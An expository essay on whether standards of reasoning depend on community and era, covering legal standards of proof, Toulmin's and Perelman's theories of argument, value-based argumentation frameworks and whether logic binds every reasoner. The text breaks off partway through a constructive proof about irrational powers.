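# Do Standards of Reasoning Depend on Community and Era? Logic, Method and Paradigm Change

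## What an epistemic standard is and how one can depend on context

An epistemic standard is a norm people use to judge beliefs, arguments or evidence. Mathematicians expect a proof before they call a statement a theorem, drug regulators expect clinical trials before they call a medicine effective, and historians date a letter by comparing it with other documents of the period. Standards differ between these communities and have changed over time within each. Philosophers, historians and sociologists disagree about what this implies. Some think that standards are tools for finding out about one world, and that some tools are better than others. Others, called epistemic relativists, think that a standard has authority only over the people who accept it. In their view, beliefs are justified only relative to a set of standards, and no set is more correct than every other.

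### Standards, rules and justification

In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, Chris Swoyer counts logic, probability theory, guidelines for revising beliefs and standards of explanation as epistemic standards, along with aims such as avoiding error and virtues such as open-mindedness. This is a broad and varied class, as Swoyer admits, and someone can be a relativist about standards of explanation while holding that logic is the same for everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* reports a narrower definition from the philosopher of science Howard Sankey, who takes an epistemic norm to be a criterion or rule that people can use to justify a belief.

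In *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, Kusch distinguishes two views of what a standard is. "Regularists" think of standards as rules or principles, such as, roughly, the principle that if something looks to you to be so and the viewing conditions are right, you have some justification for believing it. "Particularists" think of standards mainly as past achievements that later researchers try to match, as many astronomers did with Galileo's telescopic observations of the Moon. People can follow such an example without being able to state the rule they are following. Thomas Kuhn's paradigms, the shared achievements and commitments that guide research in a field, work partly in this way.

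A methodological rule is an epistemic standard for how to conduct inquiry. For example, the rule "Test drugs double-blind" requires that neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug and who received a placebo. Such rules usually depend on beliefs about the world. Blinding is useful because patients' and doctors' expectations can affect the results they report. If expectations had no such effect, blinding would be unnecessary. It is harder to find a factual belief behind the logical rule that allows one to infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". An epistemic system is the whole set of standards, both rules and examples, that a person or community accepts.

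A belief is justified when the believer's grounds for it are good enough, whether or not it is true. A traveller who reads a departure time in the official timetable has a justified belief about when the train leaves, even if the time was misprinted. A lucky guess can be true without being justified. So a relativist about justification need not say that the facts vary from group to group. But most philosophers take knowledge to require justification, and if they are right, relativism about justification implies relativism about knowledge.

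### Accepted standards and correct standards

A community can accept a standard that isn't correct. Suppose everyone in a gambling town believes that a roulette wheel is "due" to come up black after five reds, so they all treat a run of reds as good evidence for black. They accept this standard, but it is a bad one on a fair wheel because earlier spins don't influence the next.

Descriptive relativism makes only the variation claim, the factual claim that different communities or eras accept different epistemic standards. Normative relativism holds that standards of reasoning are right or wrong only relative to a framework, such as a culture, a language or a historical period. Swoyer points out that if two groups reason differently, it remains open whether both are right in their different ways, only one is, neither is, or there is no such thing as being right. For example, Aristotle thought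 that a scientific theory needed deduction from necessary, self-evident premises, while scientists today mostly ask whether its predictions come true. A historian can report this change accurately without judging whether it was an improvement.

The view most directly opposed to normative relativism is called objectivism about justification. Objectivists hold that facts about which information justifies which belief do not depend on society, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Paul Boghossian. An objectivist can accept everything historians and anthropologists discover about variation in standards, while adding only that some of the people they study were mistaken.

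Relativists also need to distinguish what is accepted from what is correct, though they draw the distinction within a framework. If thinking something right were enough to make it right, nobody could ever reason badly, even by local standards, and the word "justified" would serve no purpose. Swoyer therefore thinks relativists must explain how the users of a framework can be wrong by that framework's own standards.

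Kusch also lists methodological relativism, the position that researchers should investigate different contexts as if they were of equal value. A historian of astrology might adopt this as a working policy, to avoid explaining away everything that now looks foolish, while still believing that astrology is false.

### Three ways to depend on context

People who say that a standard depends on context can mean at least three things. Mixing up these meanings causes a good deal of confusion, so it helps to name each one.

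A single standard can require different conduct in different circumstances. Boghossian's *Three Kinds of Relativism* gives the example of slurping noodles, which is rude in some communities but a polite sign of appreciation in Tokyo. One norm covers both cases, namely that in certain matters people should behave as those around them think fitting. That norm holds everywhere, and only its application varies. Similarly, the norm "Fit your beliefs to your evidence" may require a physician of 1800 and a physician of today to believe different things about the cause of a fever, because they have different evidence. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, raises the possibility that societies with different moral beliefs are applying the same values under different conditions. He also gives the relativist's reply that this cannot explain every case, such as disputes over eating animals. Boghossian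 also sets a limit to the model, because following local custom is a plausible norm for eating noodles but not a plausible general norm for weighing evidence.

The standards themselves can differ with purpose, because people use them for different jobs. A clinic that wants to miss as few cases as possible may send patients for a scan on a weak sign of disease, but demand much stronger signs before it operates. Anyone who understands the two jobs can see why the thresholds differ.

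A standard depends on its *holder* if it is correct only for those who accept it. Epistemic relativism requires this kind of dependence. In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Relativism*, Maria Baghramian and J. Adam Carter describe relativists as holding that a standard has authority only within the context that gave rise to it. On one influential formulation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Boghossian, relativists should replace "this evidence justifies that belief" with the claim that it does so according to the epistemic system they accept.

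A rough test distinguishes dependence on the holder from other kinds of dependence on context. If changing only who accepts which standard also changes which standard is correct, while the evidence, circumstances and purpose stay the same, then the correct standard depends on the holder.

### Two standards of proof

Courts in the English-speaking world apply different standards of proof to different kinds of case. In an ordinary civil suit, such as one private party suing another for money, the claimant must show that the claim is more probable than not. American lawyers call this standard a preponderance of the evidence, and British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. According to *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, a paper on legal standards of proof, theorists often interpret this as a probability of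 guilt of around 90% or 95%, and disagree about whether that figure is too low or too high.

The same evidence can meet the civil standard of proof but not the criminal one, as happened in the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). In 1967 a New York Family Court judge found that a twelve-year-old boy had entered a locker and stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence for such a finding. When the boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but applied the lower standard in the statute. He ordered the boy into a training school for eighteen months, with possible extensions until he turned eighteen.

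The judge could agree without contradiction because there were two thresholds for the same assessment of the evidence, that the boy had probably done it but some real doubt remained. Justice John Harlan, who wrote a separate opinion supporting the Supreme Court's decision, explained why a legal system would want both. A court can only form a belief about what probably happened, and it will sometimes be wrong. It may find against a defendant who did nothing, or clear one who did what the other side alleges. A higher standard produces fewer errors of the first kind but more of the second. The two errors are about equally bad in a suit over money, but in a criminal trial, Harlan wrote, convicting the innocent is far worse than freeing the guilty.

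Harlan gave no formula, but the reasoning leads to one. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the accusation is true. Let *a* be the cost of wrongly finding against the defendant and *b* the cost of wrongly finding in the defendant's favour. A finding against the defendant is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. A finding for the defendant has an expected cost of *pb*. The court does better to find against the defendant when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pb*, that is, when

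*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the civil standard. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 90%; if it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 95%. Legal theorists dispute whether practical stakes should set the threshold. That dispute need not be settled here, because the single principle of keeping the expected harm from error low can generate both standards.

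The courtroom standards therefore depend on purpose, not on who holds them. A lawyer can accept both at once, each for its own kind of case. A criminal judge who privately thought a preponderance good enough would be making a mistake, whereas on the relativist's account the lower standard would be correct for anyone whose system contained it. In *Winship*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an accepted standard. New York's legislature had adopted the preponderance test for young offenders, and the state's highest court had upheld it by four votes to three. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a child who faces years of confinement and the stigma of a crime needs the same protection from error as an adult. It ruled that the standard was contrary to the Constitution, which the dissenters disputed. Justice Hugo Black found no such requirement in the text, and Chief Justice Warren Burger denied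 that these hearings were criminal prosecutions.

Harlan traced the criminal standard to a value judgement "of our society". A relativist could reply that another society might weigh the two errors differently, and that no fact determines which weighting is correct. That may be so, but it is a further claim about values, and it needs its own argument because the existence of two thresholds does not establish it.

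Standards of proof also change over time, and the purpose of a proceeding can again explain why. In *R (on the application of Maughan) v Her Majesty's Senior Coroner* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered what standard of proof an inquest must apply before recording a death as suicide. Earlier cases had required the criminal standard, but a majority of the court replaced it with the balance of probabilities. Lady Arden reasoned that an inquest is not a criminal proceeding, that inquests now exist largely to establish what happened and draw lessons from it, and that the stricter standard was likely to leave suicides under-recorded. Lord Kerr, dissenting, saw nothing wrong with keeping a stricter standard for suicide and unlawful killing, and thought that only Parliament could now change it. English law therefore required different standards in 2010 and 2021, but both sides in the case drew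 on shared considerations.

### From variation to relativism

The route from varied standards to relativism usually runs through an argument in three steps:

1. Different communities and eras accept different epistemic standards.
2. No neutral standard decides between them. (A neutral standard is one that all parties to a dispute accept and that does not presuppose either side's view.)
3. So no set of standards is more correct than the others.

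One can accept or deny each step separately. Someone who denies the variation claim may say that people everywhere reason by the same basic standards and differ only in their circumstances. Someone else may accept deep variation but reject step 2, arguing that the parties to real disputes nearly always share something that can settle the dispute, perhaps a respect for successful prediction.

One can also accept both premises and reject the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines a version of the argument based on the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over whether the Earth moves, and finds it invalid without a further premise connecting the lack of a neutral standard to relativism. Even without a neutral standard, one party might be right but unable to prove it to the other, or the sceptic might be right that neither system is justified.

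The conclusion can hold even without the first premise. According to Kusch, relativism requires only that alternative sets of standards could exist, so a relativist might concede that all human beings in fact share one. "No more correct" can mean that all systems are equally valid, a claim Kusch says most avowed relativists reject. More cautiously, it can mean that anyone who ranks epistemic systems must do so from within one of them, which leaves relativists free to criticise other people's standards and to learn from them.

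Many historians count Protagoras of Abdera (about 490 to 420 BC) as the first relativist. The physician Ludwik Fleck published *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* in 1935. Three books followed in 1958: Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument*, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca's *The New Rhetoric*, and Peter Winch's *The Idea of a Social Science*. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared in 1962 and Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method* in 1975.

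## How arguments persuade specialist audiences

Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's *The New Rhetoric*, both published in 1958, describe how people argue when they cannot prove their conclusions as a mathematician would. All three writers thought that formal logic, which checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises whatever the subject, leaves out most of what a judge, a physician or a historian looks for in an argument. Toulmin thought an argument's quality depends on its field, such as law or astronomy, while Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca thought it depends on the audience the arguer wants to persuade.

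### Toulmin's layout of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument*, the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin takes the law court as his model. He begins with someone who makes an assertion, which he calls a *claim*, and then has to defend it. A challenger who asks "What have you got to go on?" wants facts, which Toulmin calls *data*. If the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum might be that he was born in Bermuda. The challenger may accept the datum and still ask, "How do you get there?" More facts won't help, because the challenger can ask the same question about them. The arguer needs a *warrant*, a general statement that licenses the step from data of this kind to claims of this kind. Here the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

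Some warrants entitle the arguer to conclude "necessarily" and others only "probably" or "presumably". Toulmin calls such a word a *qualifier*. A *rebuttal* names exceptional conditions in which the warrant does not apply, for instance that both of Harry's parents were foreigners. If the challenger questions the warrant itself, the arguer has to produce its *backing*, which here is the law on British nationality.

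Toulmin thought people could set out arguments in any field this way, but that the content of each part would vary. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on Toulmin's model, trace the variation in standards mainly to the backing. Two of Toulmin's examples, one from a traffic court and one from population statistics, illustrate the difference. The claims, data and warrants in this table are his, and the other entries are simple illustrations.

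| Part of the layout | Traffic court | Population statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Wilkinson has committed an offence against the Road Traffic Acts. | Petersen is not a Roman Catholic. |
| Data | Two policemen timed him at 45 mph in a built-up area. | Petersen is a Swede. |
| Warrant | A court can find that anyone proved to have driven at over 30 mph in a built-up area has committed an offence. | One can take it that a Swede is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. |
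| Qualifier | Presumably | Almost certainly |
| Rebuttal | Unless he was driving an ambulance to an emergency | Unless his parents were Polish immigrants |
| Backing | The text of the Acts | Figures on the religious membership of Swedes |

The two warrants look alike, but people attack and defend them in different ways. The traffic warrant rests on what Parliament enacted, so it would stand even if a survey found that nine drivers in ten exceed the limit, though Parliament could abolish it. A new census could overturn the statistical warrant, but no parliament could make it true or false by a vote. A magistrate who demanded a survey of drivers before convicting Wilkinson would be looking for the wrong kind of support, as would a demographer who turned to a statute to settle the religion of Swedes.

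### What stays the same between fields

Toulmin found a similar division in modal words such as "must", "cannot" and "possible". *Fields of Argument and Modals*, the first essay of his book, opens with a joke from the magazine *Punch*. A steward on a Channel ferry tells a passenger, "You can't be sick in here, Sir." The passenger asks "Can't I?" and is sick. The steward meant that it was not allowed, while the passenger was thinking of what was physically possible.

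A speaker who says "cannot" rules something out. Toulmin calls this practical implication the *force* of the word, and he thought it was the same in every field. Pineau (2013) explains in *Toulmin's Field-dependency Thesis and the Threat of Relativism* that the *criteria*, the reasons that make the word appropriate, depend on the field. "Must" works the same way. A geometer who says that the angles of a triangle must add up to 180 degrees and a physician who says that a rash must be measles are both ruling out the alternatives. But the geometer needs a proof, while the physician needs the right symptoms and the absence of another likely cause.

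Toulmin applied the distinction to words that praise or criticize arguments. Calling a case "strong" recommends it in the same way in every field, but each field has its own tests for strength. He allowed that people can rank a legal argument against a scientific one, but he thought they were then comparing how well each argument meets the standards for its own kind, because no common standard applies to both.

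Godden (2009), in *The Epistemic Utility of Toulmin's Argument Fields*, doubts that the force of modal words such as "impossible" is constant. Theoretical physicists may have good reason to consider something that is impossible in practice. Kant argued that space could not be non-Euclidean, but physicists were right to consider the possibility anyway. Toulmin might answer that there are several kinds of impossibility, and that calling something physically impossible always rules it out as a physical event. Godden replies that the criteria would then be constant too, because every field would use the same test for physical impossibility.

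On one reading of Godden's reply, standards of reasoning depend on the question and not on who asks it. A lawyer and an engineer who both ask whether a man could physically have jumped a twelve-metre gap should get the same answer by the same tests. Their criteria differ when they ask different questions, for example when the engineer asks whether the jump was possible and the lawyer asks whether it was lawful.

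Whether Toulmin can accept that reading depends on what a field is, which he never settled. Godden's earlier paper *On Toulmin's Fields And Wittgenstein's Later Views On Logic* (2002) describes how Toulmin first grouped arguments by the "logical type" of their data and conclusions, and later in the same book by the sort of problem they address. In other works he linked fields to intellectual disciplines and to the forums where people argue. The communication scholar Charles Willard joked that the concept's most attractive feature was that it "can be made to say virtually anything".

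If fields are kinds of problem, standards depend on purpose, as the two standards of proof in the courts do. If fields are communities, and whatever a community accepts is correct for it, standards depend on who holds them, and relativism follows. Willard took the second view. Bermejo-Luque (2005), in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, describes Willard's fields as social entities with conventions that nobody can justify further, and objects that such a view would leave no reason to prefer psychology to astrology. Bermejo-Luque argues that Toulmin's fields supply only propositions that specialists take to be true, from which arguers take their data and warrants, and not standards. Pineau answers that this reading contradicts Toulmin's text, where he repeatedly tells readers to judge each field by its own standards, and concludes that Toulmin is a relativist in spite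 of himself.

Pineau is right about the text, but Toulmin also left room to criticize a field's standards, since anyone may ask for the backing of a warrant. His late lecture *Reasoning in Theory and Practice* describes standards as having a history in which the "most reflective and best informed people" in an area refine them. He included mathematics, where a proof rigorous enough for Theaetetus would not have satisfied Gauss. Calling these changes refinements implies that the later standard is better, but Toulmin did not explain how to measure the improvement.

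### Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca on audiences

Chaïm Perelman (1912–1984) was a Belgian philosopher and a leader of the country's Jewish underground during the Second World War. According to *The Intellectual and Cultural Origins* (Bolduc and Frank, 2023), he and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca wanted to know how people could reason about values after the Holocaust, when they could no longer appeal to absolutes. The logical positivists, then an influential group of philosophers, held that reason could not justify value judgements. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca responded by studying how lawyers, politicians and philosophers argue for such judgements.

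In *The New Rhetoric*, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca separated argumentation from demonstration. In a demonstration, a logician derives a theorem from axioms by fixed rules, and the derivation is correct whether or not anyone finds it persuasive. Argumentation aims at *adherence*, a person's acceptance of a thesis, which can be stronger or weaker. An arguer therefore has to start from premises that the audience already accepts. According to notes from McMaster University, the book defines an audience as everyone the speaker wishes to influence by the argument. These need not be the people the speaker is talking to. A barrister who questions a witness, for example, may be arguing to the jury.

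A speaker works with a mental picture of the audience, and the argument fails if that picture is too inaccurate. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguish two kinds of audience that a speaker may have in mind: a *particular audience*, which is a limited group such as the voters of one town, and the *universal audience*, which consists of all reasonable people. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) quotes them as calling an argument persuasive if it "only claims validity for a particular audience", and convincing if it presumes "to gain the adherence of every rational being".

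These definitions concern what the speaker claims, not how many people change their minds. Suppose a politician tells dairy farmers to support a subsidy because it will raise their incomes. The argument is persuasive in the book's sense, since it would mean little to people who pay for the subsidy and do not farm. A politician who argues that the subsidy is fair to everyone is trying to convince, even if nobody in the hall agrees. According to Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, philosophers always claim to address the universal audience, though they know that few people will read them. They think anyone who understood their reasons would have to accept their conclusions. The universal audience's agreement is therefore a matter of right rather than fact, meaning that everyone ought to agree, whether or not they do.

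Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca allow a chemist writing for other chemists to treat them as a universal audience that stands in for everyone, even though specialists seem to be a particular audience. The chemist relies on methods and results that most people have never heard of, but assumes that anyone else with the same training and information would reach the same conclusion.

Agreement among trained specialists is good evidence only if their training makes them better judges of the subject. That assumption needs support in each case, because astrologers can make it too. People who spend years studying astrology probably come to accept astrological arguments, partly because those who remain unconvinced tend to give it up.

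### The universal audience as the speaker's construction

Nobody can poll the universal audience, because each speaker constructs it from what they know of other people. According to the McMaster notes, when real people refuse to agree, the speaker can disqualify them as unreasonable or, if there are too many of them, appeal to an elite instead. A politician of 1750 who pictured reasonable humanity as propertied men could have claimed everyone's agreement while leaving most people out. The notes list the resulting objection that the standard of rationality remains relative even with a universal audience.

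The philosopher James Crosswhite sees a dilemma in Perelman's universal audience: without particular beliefs it has nothing to judge an argument by, but any beliefs it has come from a particular culture. He defends Perelman by stressing the distinction between fact and right. Others can contest a speaker's claim that all reasonable people ought to agree, whereas a speaker who merely reports local opinion has made no such claim.

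*Perelman's Universal Audience* develops this defence through an open letter from a victim of torture under General Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. The police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998, but the law lords, then Britain's highest judges, ruled out proceedings over torture committed before 1988. Writing to the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, the victim conceded the point of law but protested against it: "It was before 1988, yes, but it was pure horror". The judges claimed that their ruling had authority over every reasonable person. The victim challenged it by appealing to a different image of reasonable people, as those who can imagine what the victims suffered. On this view, the universal audience is useful because speakers can use it to challenge accepted norms, including those already presented as universal.

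The defence shows that a speaker's picture of the audience can be challenged, but not which picture is better, since the letter-writer had constructed an audience too. According to a comment quoted in the McMaster notes, an arguer can be mistaken about what is reasonable, so even the universal audience may accept a bad argument. If that is right, an argument cannot be good simply because the audience its speaker imagines would approve of it.

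### A formal model of audiences

The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon turned Perelman's idea into a formal model in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). His model extends an earlier one by Phan Minh Dung, which represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. In Dung's model, every attack counts unless another argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon wanted to explain how two people can hear the same arguments, make no logical mistakes and still disagree about what to do.

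A value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

⟨*AR*, *attacks*, *V*, *val*, *P*⟩

*AR* is a finite set of arguments, and *attacks* is the relation that holds between two arguments when one attacks the other. *V* is a set of values, such as life and property. The function *val* assigns to each argument the value it promotes. *P* is the set of possible audiences, and each audience has its own ranking of the values. The central definition is that an argument *X* defeats an argument *Y* for an audience when

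*X* attacks *Y*, and the audience does not rank *val*(*Y*) above *val*(*X*).

An attack on an argument fails for an audience that ranks the value the argument promotes above the value the attacking argument promotes. It succeeds if both arguments promote the same value.

An audience can consistently hold a set of arguments if no member defeats another and if, whenever an outside argument defeats a member, some member defeats that outside argument. Bench-Capon takes the audience's position to be a largest set of this kind. An audience that ranks all the values has exactly one position, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

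Bench-Capon's main example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Consider four arguments about what he did:

- A (life): Hal was justified, because people may use another's property to save their lives.
- B (property): It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. B attacks A.
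- C (property): Hal's act does not infringe Carla's rights if he compensates her. C attacks B.
- D (life): Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal may take the insulin even if he cannot pay, and payment cannot be a condition. D attacks C.

The table gives the arguments that each audience accepts as the dispute grows.

| Arguments put forward | Audience ranking life above property | Audience ranking property above life |
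|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | B |
| A, B and C | A and C | A and C |
| A, B, C and D | A, B and D | A, C and D |

When only A and B are considered, the two audiences disagree. For the audience that puts life first, B does not defeat A. This audience can still believe that infringing property rights is wrong, but it does not find this reason strong enough to condemn Hal. For the audience that puts property first, B defeats A and Hal was not justified. Adding C leads both audiences to agree that Hal was justified, because C promotes the same value as B and therefore defeats it for both of them. When D is added, they still agree that Hal was justified but disagree about whether he has to pay, because D defeats C only for the audience that puts life first.

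Neither audience has reasoned badly by the rules of the model. An advocate who knows the audience's ranking can work out which argument will help. If the audience cares most about property, repeating that Hal's life was at stake won't help, but offering compensation will change the outcome.

Bench-Capon built the model for arguments about what to do, and it treats disputes about facts differently. Suppose someone objects that Hal endangered Carla's life, and someone else replies that she had plenty of insulin. Whether she did is a question of fact, whatever the audience prefers. Bench-Capon treats factual arguments as promoting the value of truth and requires every audience to rank truth first. His model therefore explains reasonable disagreement about action, but does not support the idea that audiences may weigh evidence as they please.

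### How grant panels judge across disciplines

Specialists from different fields sometimes have to judge the same set of arguments together. For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied twelve panels in five American competitions for research funding in the social sciences and humanities. She drew on 81 interviews in which panellists explained how they had ranked the proposals and argued with one another. An anthropologist on such a panel might have to compare a historian's plan for archival research with a political scientist's plan to test a hypothesis on survey data.

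Grégoire Mallard, Lamont and Joshua Guetzkow analysed these interviews in *Fairness as Appropriateness* (2009) and found four styles of argument for and against proposals. Panellists using a positivist style favoured general explanations and hypothesis testing, while those using a comprehensive style looked for a detailed understanding of a subject in its context. Those using a constructivist style valued researchers' reflection on their own position and the voices of the people they studied, and those using a utilitarian style valued practical usefulness. Panellists thought a decision was fair when the panel judged each proposal by the style most appropriate to its discipline, rather than by each panellist's favourite style. The researchers call this practice "cognitive contextualization".

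The panels Lamont studied ranked all the proposals in a single order of merit, and panellists said they did this by asking how good each proposal was of its kind. This is close to Toulmin's account of ranking arguments from different fields. Lamont also found that changing the criteria from one proposal to the next made it hard for panellists to treat all applicants consistently, as they felt bound to do.

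The interviews are better evidence of what panellists considered fair than of how they reached each decision, since people who have just distributed money have some reason to describe the process as principled. The study also covers only American panels outside the natural sciences. Still, it counts against the view that disciplines are closed communities. These academics could learn enough of another discipline's standards to apply them, defer to colleagues who knew them better, and argue about whether a proposal met them. Someone can therefore use a standard correctly without adopting it for their own research.

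### Siegel's limit on contextual standards

Members of a panel can persuade one another and still all be wrong. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, treats how persuasive an argument is as independent of how well it supports its conclusion. He uses this distinction to criticize pragma-dialectics, a theory developed by Frans van Eemeren and others in Amsterdam that judges argumentation by rules for resolving differences of opinion. Siegel objects that two people can follow these rules and reach agreement while relying on an unjustified belief they share, which settles their dispute without giving their conclusion any more support.

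In an earlier paper, *Argumentative Norms* (2014), Siegel considers how far standards of argument can depend on context. He accepts that scientific arguments often must explain something well, and that legal arguments must follow rules about admissible evidence. The same argument can also be strong enough for a civil trial and too weak for a criminal one. But this claim about trials is true outside courtrooms too, so a physicist who denied it in a laboratory would be mistaken.

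Siegel then examines the general claim that what makes an argument good differs between contexts. A contextualist who presents this claim as worth believing needs a good argument for it. If that argument is good only in some contexts, people in other contexts may have an equally good argument for the opposite view, and the contextualist has no basis for saying that they are wrong. To avoid this, the contextualist needs an argument whose quality does not depend on context. Siegel grants that everyone argues from some context. He denies only that the quality of every argument is confined to the context in which someone offers it. The reasoning resembles his better-known case against relativism, but here it allows for a moderate contextualism.

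Siegel thinks Toulmin stays within the limit, because Toulmin presents the dependence of standards on fields as a truth about all fields, not one that holds only in argumentation theory. But Toulmin wrote that *all* the canons for assessing arguments depend on the field, so the canons readers use to assess his own argument must depend on a field too. He could reply that the philosophers who dispute his thesis share enough standards with him to judge it, and that those standards would be neutral in that dispute even if they did not bind everyone. This is a reasonable basis for a debate with Siegel, but it gives Toulmin no answer to someone who rejects the shared standards.

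Godden suggests that Toulmin could also reply that, even if an argument justifies its conclusion in only one field, the fact that it does so there need not depend on any field. This reply is consistent but rules out little, since it is equally true everywhere that some horoscopes meet astrologers' standards. Siegel's conclusion is about whether a norm is *legitimate* in its context, which requires more than acceptance by the people there. Godden, building on work by David Hitchcock and Robert Pinto, proposes to evaluate warrants by their reliability, roughly how well they lead from true data to true claims, and to let the required degree of reliability vary with the arguer's purpose. The traffic court and the census office could keep their different kinds of backing, while the astrologer's warrants would fail. Toulmin could adopt this test only by giving up the claim that all standards depend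 on the field, since reliability would be a standard for every field.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca can answer more directly that they address their theory to the universal audience and so claim that it is valid for every rational being, which is the kind of claim Siegel requires. Whether this answer works depends on what the claim means. If it means only that everyone *they* picture as rational would agree, an opponent who pictures different people can claim the opposite with equal right. If it means that rational people would agree whether or not anyone has pictured them correctly, it does meet Siegel's requirement. The audience a speaker imagines is then a guess about what good reasoners would accept, and the guess can be wrong.

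## Whether the rules of logic bind every reasoner

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca held that a logical demonstration does not need an audience's approval. The rules of logic are therefore the best candidates for epistemic standards that hold for everybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, Kant thought that nobody could use the understanding at all without these rules. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, wrote that they prescribe how one should think "if one is to think at all". But logicians have since built many systems that differ in which arguments are valid, and it is not obvious how even an undisputed rule bears on what anyone should believe.

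### From what follows to what to believe

An argument is valid if its form guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. Modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", is valid. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that validity is a relation between statements, and that a theory of how people should change their beliefs is a different subject. Suppose a woman believes that if a shop's website is up to date, then the shop is open. She also believes that the website is up to date. She then finds the door locked and the lights off. Her two beliefs imply that the shop is open, but she would be foolish to conclude that it is. She should give up one of the beliefs, and modus ponens does not determine which.

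So it can't be right that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs imply. That principle has other faults. Anyone who believes "I am wearing blue socks" would have to believe "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly", and endless other useless things. Anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe all their consequences, though some may have no proof short enough for anyone to read. John Broome adds that every statement implies itself, so people would be obliged to believe whatever they already believed, however carelessly they came to believe it.

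Philosophers call a principle that connects validity with norms for belief a *bridge principle*. A more plausible one forbids a combination of attitudes:

If A₁, …, Aₙ together imply C, you ought not to believe all of A₁, …, Aₙ while disbelieving C.

The woman at the shop can comply by dropping either belief. But the principle still has trouble with long arguments. An author who has carefully checked 300 statements in a book has good reason to believe each one, and also good reason to think that the book contains a mistake somewhere. The philosopher Hartry Field therefore states the norm in terms of degrees of belief. If cr(A) is a person's confidence in A, from 0 to 1, then for a valid argument it ought to be the case that

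cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (*n* − 1).

Doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. Someone who is 95% confident in each of two premises should be at least 90% confident in what follows from them. If the author is 99% confident in each of 300 statements, the doubts add up to 3. Since no doubt can be greater than 1, the norm sets no minimum for the author's confidence that all 300 are true.

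MacFarlane, in *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?*, explains how such norms could get their authority. Logic only describes what must be true if other things are true. It yields prescriptions when combined with a norm from outside logic, "Don't judge what isn't true!" On this account, a community cannot make a rule of logic good by accepting it, just as the gamblers could not make a run of reds evidence for black by agreeing that it was.

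The claim that logic binds everyone can mean several things. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, distinguishes instructions that a reasoner can follow, standards for evaluating beliefs, and grounds for praise or blame. A standard can apply even to people who are in no position to meet it, as it did to Frege. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms he had proposed for arithmetic led to a contradiction. Frege's beliefs had failed a logical standard for years, but he was hardly to blame, because the contradiction was difficult to find.

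### One theorem and two proofs

A rational number is a ratio of two whole numbers, such as 3/4. The square root of 2 is irrational, since no such ratio equals it. In *Constructive Criticism*, Litt sets out a classic proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let *r* be √2 raised to the power √2. Either *r* is rational or it is not.

- If *r* is rational, then √2 and √2 are the two irrational numbers required.
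- If *r* is irrational, raise it to the power √2. The result is (√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2, which is rational. The numbers required are then *r* and √2.

In both cases there is a suitable pair, so the theorem holds. The sentence "Either *r* is rational or it is not" relies on the *law of excluded middle*, the principle that every statement either is true or has a true negation. The proof does not establish whether *r* is rational, so someone who has read it still cannot name a pair and show that it works.

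The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer founded *intuitionism*, which treats mathematics as mental construction, and his student Arend Heyting set out its logic. For an intuitionist, proving "A or B" requires a proof of A, a proof of B, or a method that would produce one of them. Proving that a number of some kind exists requires a way to construct it. Intuitionists reject the proof by cases because it does neither. They decline to assume excluded middle in general, but they do not say that it is false or that *r* is neither rational nor irrational.

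Intuitionists can even accept most of the argument. Suppose there were no suitable pair. Then *r* could not be rational, because if it were, √2 and √2 would be a suitable pair. So *r* would be irrational, but then *r* and √2 would be a suitable pair. It is therefore impossible that there is no pair. A classical mathematician then concludes that there is one, by the rule that "not not-A" implies "A". Intuitionists reject that rule as well.

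A *constructive* proof avoids the dispute by taking √2 and log₂ 9, the power to which one must raise 2 to get 9:

√2^(log₂ 9) = 2^(½ log₂ 9) = 2^(log₂ 3) = 3.

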